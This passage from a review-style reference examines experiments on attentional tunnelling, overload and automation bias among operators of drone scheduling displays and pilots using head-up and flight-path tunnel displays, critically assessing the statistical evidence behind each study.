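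The delay button was on the map screen, so an operator who made 27 requests had to turn to that screen at least 27 times in half an hour. The people who asked for the most delays may therefore have faced the map more often than others. They could still have missed what was on it if they were thinking about the next request. But that would be cognitive tunnelling, and moving the map closer to the timeline would not fix it.

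It is also unclear how much attention operators should have given the threats. The experimenters gave participants a ranked list of six duties. Destroying targets on time was third, and avoiding damage from threats was fifth, just above answering questions in the chat window. A drone in a threat area took a hit about every ten seconds, and each hit deducted 10 points, while an average target was worth 45. Under these rules, an operator might reasonably accept 30 seconds under fire to reach a target before its deadline, which would not be tunnelling by Wickens's definition. The simulator also announced that a drone was under fire with a sound and a red message on the timeline screen, so operators could learn of the attack without looking at the map.

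Mitchell and colleagues also report lower situation awareness among users of the recommending timeline than among users of the automatic version in the busy session (p = 0.034). This adds little, because most of the measures behind the rating also affected the performance score. They based the rating on how often drones stayed under fire, how long drones circled needlessly, how many targets operators missed through inattention and how many replanning events they handled successfully. The researchers dropped a more independent measure, the accuracy of answers to questions in the chat window, when it disagreed with the rating. Cummings and Mitchell later give the same p-values for two components of situation awareness but attribute them to the chat questions, so at least one description is probably mistaken.

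### The drone that circled for nearly five minutes

Losing track of a drone can lead to further mistakes, as happened in one busy session. The operator left drone 2 circling at a target for nearly five minutes before realising that it had stopped carrying out its mission. The operator then sent it towards a later target, gave up halfway and ordered it back to base. Around the same time, drone 3 circled at another target for several minutes, and the operator then routed it through the nearest threat area. Drone 4 missed a target. Drone 1 reached its target, but the operator did not fire in time. Cummings and Mitchell counted six missed targets in the session.

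The case resembles the invented one at the start of this reference, but neither account specifies which version of the aid the operator was using, and it could have been the text table. The researchers call the case an example of "cognitive saturation", their term for the point where a person can no longer combine information from several sources or put tasks in the right order. This is closer to overload than to tunnelling. Mitchell and colleagues add that once the operator gave up on drone 2, control of the other three improved dramatically.

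The case also does not show that the operator was ignoring the map in particular, because the operator seems to have missed all the available signs. A circling drone stays in one place on the map, and the status panel on the other screen shows it as loitering. With any of the timelines, the drone's icon would also no longer match the colour of the current block in its schedule.

A second operator became confused about how to reroute a drone and left it circling for even longer, more than seven minutes, so it missed its three remaining targets. But the operator kept two of the other drones close to their planned routes and did better overall than the first operator, who had tried to manage all four at once. Neglecting a task for several minutes can be part of a successful strategy when an operator has too much to do and chooses the right task to neglect.

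### Wrong targets and automation bias

During each session, headquarters cancelled some targets by sending a red chat message with an audible alert. Operators or the software still destroyed eight cancelled targets, seven in the busy sessions and one in the quieter ones. Each person nominally had three chances to make this mistake in the busy session and two in the quieter one, so the error rates were roughly 19 and 4 per cent, a significant difference (p = 0.034).

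These errors seemed more common with the text table and the automatic version than with the plain and recommending timelines. Cummings and Mitchell suggest that users of the automatic version showed automation bias, since they let the software fire without checking its targets against the latest orders. But the four versions did not differ significantly in wrong targets (p = 0.878), and the text table had the worst record. Automation bias cannot explain the mistakes of its users, because they had to arm and fire every weapon themselves. Mitchell and colleagues suggest that those users had fallen into an automatic routine of checking and firing, or had too little time between the cancellation and the deadline.

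Users of the automatic version correctly stopped the software from arming or firing on 13 occasions. They used the veto box for only five of these. For the other eight, they removed the target from the drone's plan, which took more steps and suggests that they understood why the attack had to stop.

Although the timeline with recommendations had the worst overall scores, it tied with the plain timeline for the fewest wrong targets. Its users may have neglected some things, but they generally kept track of their orders.

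### Other explanations for the low scores

Tunnelling is one explanation for the recommending timeline's poor result, and the researchers themselves mention several others.

Overload is the obvious alternative explanation, since the harm appeared only in the busy session, when long queues of waiting drones formed late in the mission. Users of the recommending timeline also tended to rate that session as more demanding than other operators did, but the difference was not significant (p = 0.126). Over both sessions, however, operators rated their workload about the same with all four versions (p = 0.779).

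Users of the recommending timeline answered questions in the chat window faster than users of the text table did (p = 0.017). The researchers treated fast answers as a sign of spare mental capacity, which would also count against overload. But the chat window was on the same screen as the timeline, so a person who rarely looked away from that screen would see each question sooner, however busy they were. The fast answers could therefore reflect either spare capacity or where people were looking, and the second explanation would slightly favour tunnelling.

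Cummings and colleagues think poor stopping rules mattered more. A stopping rule is a person's criterion for deciding that a plan is good enough and moving on. Operators who lacked one would keep asking for a delay until they got it, whatever else needed attention. Mitchell and colleagues think people also overestimated their chances of a late approval.

Judging by the approval formula, persistence seems less foolish than this implies. Two minutes before a deadline, a single request has a 23 per cent chance of success. If the simulator decided each request independently, an operator who asked every ten seconds would make six requests in under a minute, with a 72 per cent chance that at least one would succeed. Persisting may still have been a mistake, because another drone's entire arming and firing window lasted only 30 seconds and could pass during that minute.

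Continuing to request delays is also a kind of tunnelling, on a goal rather than a display. The main competing explanation is that the look of the display held operators' attention. If operators were instead determined to win a delay, softer highlighting would do little, but a limit on repeated requests might help.

The lack of information about uncertainty could have had the same effect. The timeline highlighted near and distant conflicts in the same way, and Cummings and Mitchell conclude that operators under pressure treated all the predicted conflicts as equally likely. The operators knew that distant predictions were less reliable, but they may have forgotten this when they were busy, or found it too vague to use. The nearest conflicts were the most likely to be real, but delays were easiest to get for the furthest ones, and the display did not help operators weigh likelihood against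 ease of delay.

*Decision Support Design for Workload Mitigation in Human Supervisory Control* (Brzezinski and Cummings, 2006) describes adding a small bar beside the delay button that rated the chance of approval as low, medium or high. This addressed only half the problem, since the bar did not show whether the conflict was likely to happen. The researchers also replaced the highlighting with a simple dashed outline and, in the redesign called StarVis, added a preview of how a delay would affect the schedule. Because so many things changed at once, no one could tell from a better result which of the original faults had mattered.

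Some of the aid's advice may also have been bad. Each recommendation removed one conflict but sometimes created another, and a delay at one target could make the drone late for those that followed. An operator who followed such advice could end up with a worse schedule even while dividing attention well between the two screens. The highlighting and the recommendations always appeared together, so the experiment cannot separate any harm from drawing attention to the display from any harm caused by bad advice.

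All these explanations are compatible, and the cycle that Cummings and colleagues describe includes most of them. The experiment gives reasonable grounds to suspect that this aid encouraged too many delay requests when operators were busy, but much weaker grounds to say that the timeline held their gaze. Mitchell and colleagues warn that the poor result is probably specific to their design, which put no limit on the number of conflicts the aid could highlight, and that better-trained operators might have performed differently.

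### An earlier simulation with a chat window

A year before the MAUVE report, Cummings had described people becoming absorbed in a chat window, which is much plainer than a coloured timeline. *The Need for Command and Control Instant Message Adaptive Interfaces* (Cummings, 2004) reports simulations in which 42 Navy personnel supervised Tomahawk missiles that they could redirect in flight. One screen showed a map, and the other had the chat window and a table for choosing which missile to redirect. Simulated superiors used the chat to ask questions such as how many targets the missiles had destroyed.

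The experimenters told participants repeatedly that redirecting missiles came first and answering questions came last. Many still answered every question before turning to an urgent redirection. This is in one respect a better example of misplaced attention than the threat areas in MAUVE, because the instructions made clear which task mattered more.

To estimate how much messaging hurt performance, Cummings classified people as "chatty" if they were still answering a message ten seconds after learning that a missile needed redirecting. Chattiness had a correlation of −0.292 with overall performance, accounting for about 9 per cent of the variation in scores. It remained a significant predictor in a regression that included the experiment's other main variables (p = 0.015). The p-value for the correlation was 0.008, but with one observation for each of the 42 people it would be about 0.06.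 The analysis presumably counted more than one session per person, which makes the evidence look stronger than it is.

Cummings calls the analysis exploratory because it was not part of the original design. The score was based partly on decision time, so finishing a message before redirecting a missile would almost automatically lower it. People who were slow at everything would also tend to spend longer on chat messages and score poorly. Ten seconds is also a short time, and a person who finishes a half-written answer is not necessarily stuck on it.

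Still, the finding makes it less likely that colour and highlighting alone explain the tunnelling. A chat window is only text, but it presents small, answerable questions from someone in authority. A refused delay request similarly leaves the operator with something unfinished and an easy way to try again. The experimenters also used the chat questions to measure workload and situation awareness, so the questions may have caused some of the inattention they were supposed to detect. The MAUVE sessions used the same kind of questions, twelve in each half-hour.

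## Experiments that redesigned the timeline

Brzezinski and Cummings redesigned the recommending timeline to show how likely headquarters was to approve a delay and how the delay would affect the rest of the schedule.

The redesign also made conflicts less conspicuous, marking them with a dashed outline around only the targets involved. It replaced the written recommendations with a small shape for each drone, called StarVis, which showed the drone's current schedule problems and could preview the effects of a delay.

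The approval bar beside the delay button showed "low" for targets in the next five minutes, "medium" for those five to ten minutes away and "high" for anything later. If the simulator kept its earlier approval formula, "low" covered any chance of approval from zero to 49 per cent.

### How to read StarVis

When a drone has no schedule problems in the next 15 minutes, its StarVis is a plain grey rectangle. As problems appear, triangles grow from the left half of the rectangle for late arrivals and from the right half for TOT conflicts. A triangle at the top stands for high-priority targets, one at the side for medium and one at the bottom for low. The triangle is taller when more targets are affected.

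*Global vs. local decision support for multiple independent UAV schedule management* (Cummings and Brzezinski, 2010) gives an example in which one drone will be late for a low-priority target. Three of its other targets, one medium-priority and two low-priority, conflict with other drones' targets. Next to the shape is a list of these targets, each with a checkbox. An operator considering a delay to the medium-priority target ticks its box, which switches StarVis to its "what if" mode. Yellow triangles then show problems the delay would create, and triangles split between grey and yellow show existing problems that would remain.

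| Problem | Targets affected now | Targets affected if headquarters grants the delay |
|---|---|---|
| Late arrival, high priority | 0 | 1 |
| Late arrival, low priority | 1 | 1 |
| Conflict, medium priority | 1 | 1 |
| Conflict, low priority | 2 | 1 |

The total is four either way, but the delay would replace a minor conflict with a late arrival at an important target, so the operator should not request it. With only the timeline, the operator would have to imagine the target in a later slot and work out when the drone would reach each target after it. However, the preview assumes that headquarters will agree to the delay, and the operator had to look at the approval bar on the map screen to see how likely that was.

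StarVis is a configural display, a single geometric form whose shape depends on several variables. Such displays are meant to have emergent features, which are properties of the whole figure rather than of any one part. Four plain rectangles show at a glance that nothing is wrong, and one large, spiky figure shows which drone has the most problems. With a table, the operator would have to read and compare 24 numbers to get the same information (four drones, two kinds of problem and three priorities).

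The figure's overall size can mislead, though, because it reflects the number of problems and not their seriousness. Two low-priority conflicts produce a taller triangle than one high-priority late arrival. StarVis was also hard to learn. Brzezinski and Cummings report that most users needed more explanation than the training documents provided.

### One drone at a time or all four

The designers could not decide how much of the schedule the preview should cover, so they built two versions that looked almost the same until an operator ticked a target. In the local version, operators could tick one target for each drone, and each tick showed the effects on that drone's schedule only. The quasi-global version put all the problem targets in one list, let operators tick as many as they liked and showed the combined effects on all four drones. It was only "quasi" global because it did not work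 out the best overall schedule.

Fifteen people took part, five using each version and five using the timeline alone. They were students and young professionals aged 20 to 31, none with military experience. Each completed a quieter and a busier session, as in the first MAUVE experiment.

The local version clearly did best. The table gives the p-value for each of the three pairwise comparisons, corrected for multiple comparisons.

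| Measure | Local against timeline alone | Local against quasi-global | Quasi-global against timeline alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Performance score | 0.028 | 0.003 | 0.482 |
| Score minus 5 points per delay request | 0.009 | 0.004 | 0.903 |
| Situation awareness | 0.004 | 0.013 | 0.775 |
| Workload, as rated by participants | 0.142 | 0.052 | 0.834 |

All the significant differences favoured the local version. Speed in answering chat questions, the other measure of workload, did not differ significantly among the three displays (p = 0.631).

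This is better evidence than the first experiment provided. With five people per group, two groups would separate completely by chance less than 1 per cent of the time, compared with 10 per cent for groups of three. But with only five people, one unusually good operator can still make a real difference to a group's results. The best performer had the local version but wrote, "I didn't use the [local StarVis] much at all", so that score may reflect the operator's ability more than the display.

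The situation awareness ratings provide limited additional evidence because they again correlated strongly with the performance score (r = 0.828). Still, in the busy session, ratings hardly changed for users of the local version but fell sharply for the other two groups (p = 0.018 for the interaction). Nobody with the local version fired at a cancelled target, but the other groups made so few of these errors that the difference was not significant.

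### Why the wider view did not help

With the quasi-global version, ticking one box could make triangles appear on all four shapes, and the operator had to look at each of them to judge a single delay. Brzezinski's 2008 master's thesis, *StarVis*, suggests that this overloaded people with information. The workload measures only partly support this explanation. Users of the quasi-global version reported a heavier workload than users of the local one, though the difference was marginal. They did not report a significantly heavier workload than people who had no StarVis.

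The quasi-global version also made it harder to compare options. Suppose drones 2 and 4 are in conflict. With the local version, the operator ticks one target for each drone and sees the two possible delays side by side. With the quasi-global version, ticking both shows what would happen if headquarters delayed both, but the operator is choosing between them. So the operator has to tick one target, remember the result, untick it and try the other.

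Cummings and colleagues counted how often people toggled, or repeatedly selected and deselected the same target. The average was 18.2 with the quasi-global version and 8.7 with the local one. Cummings and Brzezinski later wrote that only users of the quasi-global version toggled, which these counts contradict. Toggling suggests that people were struggling to compare options, but the counts do not show how much time it took. If all 18 toggles happened in one half-hour session, there would be about one every 100 seconds, and each could have taken a moment or led to a long study of the schedule.

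Much of the additional information may not have been worth the effort. The drones fly independently, so delaying drone 4's target does not make drone 2 late. Any new conflict from the delay must involve drone 4, so it should appear on drone 4's shape even in the local version. For a single delay, the other three shapes would mostly show the same conflicts from the other drones' side. The wider view should be most useful for planning several delays together, but then the order of the requests also matters, and few operators have time to work that out while drones are waiting.

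Cummings and Brzezinski conclude that aids for urgent work should perhaps have a local scope. The experiment supports this only loosely, because the two versions differed in how many drones the preview covered and in how easily people could compare options. A wider view with side-by-side comparison might have done better. *Designing an Interactive Local and Global Decision Support System* (Ryan, Cummings and colleagues, 2011) describes an aid for scheduling aircraft carrier decks that still included a wider view, combined with a local one.

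### Late arrivals before conflicts

Unlike a late arrival, a conflict often needs no action. Arming and firing take 6 to 14 seconds for each drone, and the windows for doing so last 30 seconds in total. An operator with nothing else to do could therefore handle two drones in 12 to 28 seconds, even if their windows coincided exactly.

The best performers seem to have understood this. Scores tended to be higher for participants who eliminated more late arrivals (r = 0.553) and lower for those who eliminated more conflicts (r = −0.366). One participant wrote that the conflict indicator was a warning to be alert but had "no influence on my planning".

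These correlations count each person's two sessions separately, as Cummings's analysis of chat messages apparently did. With one observation per person, the p-value would be about 0.03 instead of 0.002 for late arrivals, and about 0.18 instead of 0.047 for conflicts. Eliminating a late arrival also gives the operator a chance to destroy the target, which raises the score directly. The measures count how many problems people eliminated, not which ones they tackled first.

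A more basic flaw in the correlation between delay requests and low scores (r = −0.550) is that the score already subtracted five points for every request, so people who asked for more delays would tend to score lower even if the requests did no other harm. Fewer requests also do not explain the success of the local version. The three groups did not differ significantly in how many delays they requested, and the local version kept its lead when the researchers controlled for requests statistically.

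It is also unclear how much StarVis affected people's priorities. The correlation between eliminating late arrivals and scoring well was 0.715 among people with the timeline alone and 0.721 with the local version, but only 0.102 with the quasi-global version. Some people evidently worked out what mattered without help, and the quasi-global preview may have made that harder.

If late arrivals matter more than conflicts, a display could leave conflicts out. The designers tried this with BarVis, a bar chart that shows only late arrivals, with current ones above the line and those that a delay would cause below it. *Decision support visualizations for schedule management of multiple unmanned aerial vehicles* (Brzezinski, Seybold and Cummings, 2007) compared BarVis with StarVis and with no aid. Performance was best and rated workload was lowest with StarVis. Performance with BarVis was lower but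 stayed consistent as the pace of the mission changed.

Cummings and Brzezinski take this to mean that operators need to know about conflicts too. That is plausible because an operator who expects a busy minute can clear other work beforehand without requesting a delay. But BarVis differed from StarVis in shape as well as content, so the result might partly reflect how easily people read stars and bars.

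### Which changes made the difference?

The designers draw several rules from this work: make important information the most salient, show the consequences and uncertainty of each option, and limit how much of the schedule an aid presents at once. The rules are sensible, but the 15-person experiment tested some more thoroughly than others.

| Design rule | Change to the display | How well the experiment isolated its effect |
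|---|---|---|
| Match salience to importance | Dashed outlines replaced the strong highlighting | Not at all; all three groups apparently had the outlines |
| Show uncertainty | The bar rated the chance of approval | Not at all; everyone had the bar |
| Show consequences | StarVis previewed the effects of a delay | Partly; StarVis also summarised current problems and made late arrivals easier to see |
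| Limit scope | The local version previewed one drone at a time | Partly; it also made options easier to compare |

The experiment therefore leaves open whether the old highlighting had caused the trouble. Testing this would have required giving some participants the old highlighting and others the outlines, with everything else the same. Cummings and colleagues instead compare the new participants with those in the first experiment and suggest that neither version of StarVis caused the earlier fixation on future conflicts. But the participants in the first experiment were mostly air force officers, trainees or pilots, and the simulator had changed in several ways.

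The groups with a timeline and no StarVis show how risky such comparisons are. In the first experiment, users of the plain timeline requested more delays in the busy session than in the quieter one. In the second, people with the timeline alone requested fewer delays in the busy session. The reversal might be due to the outlines or the approval bar, but it might also be due to chance.

None of these studies measured how often people looked at the map. The software recorded mouse clicks and the contents of both screens, but not eye movements. The closest evidence is one part of the situation awareness rating, which counted the times a drone took more than three hits in a threat area without any response from the operator. The researchers combined this count with the other parts of the rating. StarVis was on the timeline screen, so it could have raised scores by improving decisions about the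 schedule while people looked at the map even less than before. It could equally have helped them make those decisions sooner and return to the map.

### The Air Force timeline

Ruff and Calhoun (2013), in *Human Supervision of Multiple Autonomous Vehicles*, describe an experiment in which people supervised four drones on surveillance missions, sometimes with and sometimes without a timeline developed at the US Air Force Research Laboratory. They performed better with the timeline on all 12 types of task, and significantly better on eight.

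The improvement extended to secondary tasks in other windows. The tunnelling account predicts the opposite, because a display that holds attention too long should make people slower or less accurate elsewhere. Ruff and Calhoun suggest that the timeline reduced overall workload and left more attention for other tasks.

The Air Force timeline added new controls as well as a new view of the schedule, so part of the benefit may have come from the controls. In MAUVE, operators saw a conflict on the timeline but requested the delay on the map screen. The Air Force timeline let operators act directly on the timeline, for example by dragging a new mission onto a drone's bar or sending a drone back to refuel. Without it, operators had to do the same work through several windows, mostly by selecting symbols on the map.

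The missions were also easier than those in MAUVE, since each needed only one drone and few had tight time limits. The recommending timeline did no detectable harm in MAUVE's quieter session either, so the two sets of results do not really conflict. The laboratory also designed a timeline for urgent attacks involving several drones, with one line per target instead of one per drone. Its most automated version highlighted the drone it recommended for the task. This would have been a much closer comparison with MAUVE, but the researchers had not finished testing it when they wrote the report. They also do not mention measuring how often people looked at the map.

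The laboratory tested some basic features of timelines separately. People read horizontal and vertical timelines about equally well, though most preferred the horizontal one. The way the timeline moved made more difference. *Portraying the Passage of Time in a Timeline Interface for Supervisory Control* (Stanard, Dudenhofer and colleagues, 2011) compared a timeline that slides past a fixed marker for the current time with a fixed timeline and a moving marker. People answered questions fastest and most accurately with the sliding timeline at the faster of two speeds, especially when the questions involved planning.

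Those participants only had to read the timeline. Motion is one of the features Wickens and Yeh associate with compelling displays, so a sliding timeline might be harder to look away from as well as easier to read. A test with a single display can detect only the improvement in readability.

### Newer studies

Recent experiments have mostly changed something other than the timeline's design. *Eyes on the Mission* (2026) tests decision support that uses an eye tracker to respond to where operators look. In *Experimental Evaluation of Pilot Visual Response*, a pilot uses a map and a mission timeline to assign tasks to up to seven drones, much like a MAUVE operator. However, the pilot is instructed to look at particular drones, so the study can measure how people respond to that instruction but not whether they would have looked there without it.

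*FleetScape* (2026) centres the display on space instead of time. Pilots supervised 5, 10 or 15 drones through a mixed-reality model of the area, laid out like a sand table. Inspections per drone fell slightly between 5 and 10 drones and more steeply between 10 and 15. The pilots consistently described the model as their main interface, and one reported relying less on the flat minimap during active control, except when the three-dimensional view made it hard to judge alignment. Operators can evidently favour a spatial display as well as a timeline, and this need not be a problem if they know when to check the other display.

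## Experiments that test whether people notice an unexpected event

None of the timeline experiments directly measured what operators failed to see on the map. Aviation researchers use a more direct test, in which pilots fly uneventfully for a while with a display that might hold their attention too strongly. The researchers then present one important event that the display does not show, such as another aircraft rolling onto the runway. A second group faces the same event with a plainer display. If the first group misses the event more often, the display is probably responsible.

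The second group is essential because people miss many unexpected events whatever display they use. Pilots missed 32 per cent of them across the 25 cockpit simulation studies that Wickens and colleagues pooled.

The event must also be a surprise, because people notice much more once they know what might happen. *Inattentional Blindness with Augmented Reality HUDS* (De Oliveira Faria and Gabbard, 2025) cites an analysis of driving studies in which drivers took twice as long to detect completely unexpected events as anticipated ones. Wickens and Yeh point out that researchers can therefore present such an event to each participant only once, because afterwards the participant knows that the experiment contains surprises. In the pooled cockpit studies, pilots missed 50 per cent of first events outside the window but 23 per cent of later ones. Part of that gap may be due to the displays, because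 more of the first-event studies used a compelling display. Pilots missed 41 per cent of both first and later events on the cockpit instruments, a result the researchers had not expected.

Each participant can be surprised only once, so these experiments have low statistical power. A participant contributes a single yes or no, whereas a reaction-time experiment can collect a hundred responses from each person. For the same reason, researchers must test each display on a different group of pilots, and one group may happen to contain more observant pilots.

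Suppose pilots truly miss 52 per cent of unexpected events with one display and 28 per cent with another. An experiment with 20 pilots per group would find a significant difference about one time in three. To find it four times in five, researchers would need about 64 pilots per group. Few simulator studies are that large, so much of the evidence comes from pooling small experiments that used different events and displays.

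The test shows how much a display impairs performance when something rare happens, but neither a missed event nor any other bad outcome proves tunnelling as Wickens defines it.

### Head-up displays and the aircraft on the runway

Concern about head-up displays began with a simulator study at NASA by Fischer, Haines and Price in 1980. As pilots came in to land, an aircraft taxied onto the runway. De Oliveira Faria and Gabbard report that pilots took longer to respond with a head-up display than with ordinary instruments below the windscreen, and that two of the eight pilots never noticed the aircraft. With so few pilots, the true miss rate could be anywhere from about 3 to 65 per cent. The two displays also used different formats. Wickens and Long later repeated the test with more statistical power and identical symbols in both positions, and pilots were still slower to respond with the head-up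 display.

Fadden, Ververs and Wickens combined 22 studies that compared head-up with head-down displays. According to Wickens and Yeh, pilots performed better overall with head-up displays, which spare them from looking down. However, they were slightly worse at detecting individual events during landing, though not during take-off or cruise, and the difference was significant only for unexpected events. Wickens and Yeh conclude that the advantages far outweigh the disadvantages and suggest addressing the disadvantages through training.

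The later pooled analysis of 25 studies showed a different pattern. Pilots with a head-up display missed 37 per cent of first events and pilots without one missed 48 per cent, but the difference was not significant. On later events, pilots with a head-up display missed significantly more, 40 per cent compared with 28 per cent. Wickens and colleagues note, however, that several of the studies without a head-up display had another compelling display low in the cockpit, which may have hidden a harmful effect of head-up displays on noticing first events. It is therefore uncertain whether head-up displays interfere only with true surprises.

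A recent test on real roads suggests that people can also miss events they have been asked to watch for. De Oliveira Faria and Gabbard asked people to drive while reading text messages on a head-up display and watching for events ahead. The drivers missed more events as the display became more visually demanding. However, reading messages is a distraction from driving, whereas a pilot's head-up display shows information needed for flying.

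These results provide little evidence about whether a timeline stops operators from turning to the map. An aircraft on the runway is directly behind the symbols, so a pilot who misses it may be looking straight at it. Such a miss is inattentional blindness, or sometimes poor visibility, because bright symbols can hide what is behind them. An operator with two screens has a different problem because the threat is on a different screen from the timeline.

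The results are more useful as a warning about one possible remedy, drawing the schedule on top of the map. This would save eye movements and might help with routine work, but an operator reading the schedule could look right at a new threat area without noticing it. In the gorilla experiment, the gorilla's distance from where people were watching made little difference to whether they noticed it.

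### The flight-path tunnel

The evidence closest to the tunnelling account comes from studies of the "highway in the sky" display, which shows the route as a tunnel. Wickens and Yeh summarise seven experiments that compared conventional instruments with a tunnel set in a computer-drawn picture of the terrain. Both displays were below the windscreen, with a wide view of the outside world beyond. During routine flight, a hazard, typically a blimp or an unmanned aircraft, occasionally appeared outside but not on any navigation display.

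Pilots generally followed their route more accurately with the tunnel, but they missed 52 per cent of the hazards, compared with 28 per cent with conventional instruments. In one of the experiments, researchers tracked pilots' eyes and linked the missed hazards to more time looking at the tunnel display. This is a large increase, but if 28 per cent is a fair baseline, more than half of the misses would have happened without the tunnel.

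The analysis of 25 studies gives similar figures for first events outside the window. Pilots missed 55 per cent of them with a tunnel and 33 per cent without one. The two analyses probably share some experiments, so they should not count as independent confirmation.

The seven experiments also do not show whether the tunnel or the terrain picture caused the trouble. *Now you see it, now you don't* describes a test in which pilots looked for changes in images of flight displays. They typically took seven seconds longer with terrain pictures than with conventional displays, and made more errors. A detailed background can evidently make changes harder to find because it adds clutter, not necessarily because attention gets stuck.

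The results also depend on which unexpected event is used. Fadden, Ververs and Wickens compared a tunnel with conventional guidance, both on a head-up display. Pilots using the tunnel took about four seconds longer to notice that the runway was out of line with their guidance, a marginally significant difference. They did much better at noticing a blocked exit after landing, but there were too few observations for that advantage to be significant. An experiment with only one of these events could have suggested either that the tunnel helps or that it hurts.

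The tunnel studies resemble a timeline beside a map more closely than the head-up studies do, because the pilots were looking at one display while something happened elsewhere. But the tunnel guides the pilot's steering from moment to moment, so a pilot who looks away may drift off course. MAUVE's drones flew themselves, so an operator could look away from the timeline for several seconds with little consequence.

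The hazards were also much stranger than anything in MAUVE. The pilots had no reason to expect a blimp, whereas MAUVE operators knew that threat areas could appear. The 52 per cent figure is therefore a poor estimate of how often operators would miss a new threat area. It may be a better estimate of how often they would miss something they had never seen before, such as the map freezing without warning.

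### When the tunnel helped pilots notice

In the weather experiment by Iani and Wickens, forty pilots each flew three simulated approaches through mountains. Half had the tunnel, while the others received the same guidance as written headings and altitudes. Both groups saw the computer-drawn terrain.

A small map in the corner of the display showed the route and areas of bad weather. Nothing unusual happened on the first two flights. On the third, one weather system changed direction about 45 seconds before the pilots had to choose between a short route and a detour. It moved too slowly for anyone to see the change as it happened, so pilots could notice it only by checking the map over time. Half the pilots also heard a radio call about the storm.

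Afterwards, 60 per cent of the pilots with the tunnel said they had noticed the change, compared with 20 per cent of the others (p < 0.01).

The researchers had based their predictions on a simple model of switching between an ongoing task, here following the flight path, and an interrupting task, here dealing with the weather. In this model the tasks compete, so whatever helps one should harm the other. A compelling display should keep attention on the ongoing task, while a noticeable or important interruption should draw it away.

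| Change | Effect on flying: predicted | Effect on flying: found | Effect on the weather task: predicted | Effect on the weather task: found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add a radio call | Worse | No change | Better | Better |
| Make the weather more dangerous | Worse | Worse | Better | No change |
| Use the tunnel | Better | Worse just after a dangerous change | Worse | Better |

The last row contradicts the tunnelling account most directly. The entry for flying can mislead, because the researchers measured disruption as a percentage of each pilot's error just before the weather changed. Pilots with the tunnel were much more accurate overall, straying 15 metres from the path on average, compared with 203 metres for pilots without it. If an error doubled from 15 to 30 metres, it would count as a large disruption but still be excellent flying.

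Iani and Wickens suggest that easier flying may have freed more attention than the tunnel drew in this experiment. Older laboratory research fits this explanation. In the 1970s, Neisser showed people a film of a ball game in which a woman with an umbrella walked through. Viewers following the passes often missed her, but were more likely to notice her when the task was easier.

The experiment's main weakness is that the pilots reported from memory. The researchers did not count pilots who said they had noticed the weather only after the radio call, yet the call raised the share who reported noticing from 40 to 80 per cent with the tunnel and from none to 40 per cent without it. Some pilots may have misremembered when they noticed. The clearest comparison is between pilots who heard no call. Four of the ten with the tunnel noticed the weather, and none of the ten without it did. If the tunnel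 had no effect, a difference at least that large in either direction would arise by chance about one time in eleven.

Noticing the event more often also had little effect on which route pilots took. Eleven of the 20 pilots with the tunnel stayed on the short route, compared with 13 of the others.

Even so, this experiment is in some ways a better model of drone supervision than the blimp experiments. Checking the weather was part of the pilots' job, as checking for threats is part of a drone operator's, and in both cases the change appeared on a map. Iani and Wickens suggest that these differences explain why their result departed from earlier ones. But their map was in the corner of the same display as the tunnel, so glancing at it took little effort, whereas looking at a map on a separate screen requires a larger movement.

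The explanation also applies only to displays that make work easier. The Air Force timeline appears to have made work easier, and its users performed better on secondary tasks. MAUVE's recommending timeline may have saved people some effort in finding conflicts but encouraged them to use that effort on requesting delays.

### The taxi map

Pilots may look at a display more often simply because it is useful. Wickens and Yeh describe a 2018 experiment by Yeh and colleagues in which crews taxied in poor visibility with an electronic airport map. The map sometimes showed their own aircraft as a moving symbol. When the symbol was shown, captains spent much more time looking at the map, almost as much as looking out of the window. First officers' scanning did not change.

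The crews taxied just as well and responded just as well when the symbol unexpectedly failed. Wickens and Yeh conclude that the extra looking was not a problem because the symbol had made it easier for captains to find their position.

This is good evidence that spending more time on a display does not always worsen performance. It is weaker evidence that the captains would have noticed unexpected events elsewhere, because the surprise was on the map itself. A captain who looked at the map too much would have been well placed to see the symbol fail but might have missed a vehicle on the taxiway. The captain also had a first officer who could keep watch, while a drone supervisor may be working alone.

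### Zooming in on a target

In *Workload Demands of Remotely Piloted Vehicle Supervision and Control*, Wickens and Dixon (2002) had 18 student pilots each control one simulated drone. The screen showed a camera image, a map, a message box and four gauges. On each leg of a mission, the pilot flew to a target, zoomed in and answered questions about the weapons around it. Along the way, the pilot had to look for a camouflaged target in the camera image and watch for any gauge needle that entered a red zone.

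Inspecting a target was difficult because the pilot had to steer the camera while the drone circled, keep the target in view and work out which weapons were to its north, south, east or west. Pilots took 7 to 10 seconds longer to deal with a gauge failure during an inspection than in routine flight. When a failure occurred during an inspection, the two jobs together took at least as long as they would have taken separately, which suggests that pilots could not overlap them.

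An alarm sound helped pilots detect gauge failures during routine flight but gave no significant benefit during inspections. Wickens and Dixon call this "cognitive lockout" and suggest that pilots either did not register the sound or decided to ignore it until they had finished the inspection. Pilots who decided to ignore the sound had still noticed it, and waiting might have been a sensible choice.

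Handling a failure also made pilots miss targets. Pilots without alarms or automated navigation found about 50 per cent of the camouflaged targets when no failure had just occurred, but only 17 per cent when a gauge failed soon after the target came into view. The pilot had to identify the failed gauge and type in the drone's coordinates, and by then the target might have passed out of sight.

The evidence that pilots missed gauge failures while zoomed in is weaker. Wickens and Dixon report a drop in detection from 85 to 72 per cent, but when they combined all versions of the task, detection did not differ significantly between inspections and routine flight. The test was also lenient. A failure stayed visible for about 30 seconds, starting roughly five seconds into the inspection, and inspecting a camouflaged target took about 15 seconds on average. A pilot could ignore the gauges until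 the inspection was over and still have around 20 seconds to notice the failure. The study did not track eye movements, so it cannot show whether pilots did this or glanced frequently between the windows.

The pilots knew that hidden targets and gauge failures would occur, so these events were not strictly surprises. This makes the study more relevant to everyday drone supervision, but it also makes overload a more likely explanation than tunnelling for what they missed. If the pilots were overloaded, reducing their workload should have helped them notice more. When software took over the navigation, they found 90 per cent of the camouflaged targets that came into view, up from about two-thirds.

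*Using Interference Models to Predict Performance in a Multiple-Task UAV Environment* (Wickens, Dixon and Chang, 2003) extended the simulation to 24 pilots with one or two drones. The second drone worsened performance on all three tasks, but alarm sounds and automated navigation each reduced the loss. The alarms let pilots monitor the gauges largely in parallel with other work, so complete lockout is probably limited to the most demanding moments.

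An operator comparing several possible delays on a timeline may have similar moments, because this also requires keeping a complicated arrangement in mind. But reading a timeline does not require continuous camera control, and the operator can stop halfway without losing sight of a target. The drone study is therefore better evidence about the risks of difficult work in general than about the risks of timelines.

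### Cues that leave something out

The recommending timeline pointed operators to particular conflicts, so experiments on target cues are also relevant. In these experiments, software marks a likely target, and researchers test whether people overlook something important that is unmarked.

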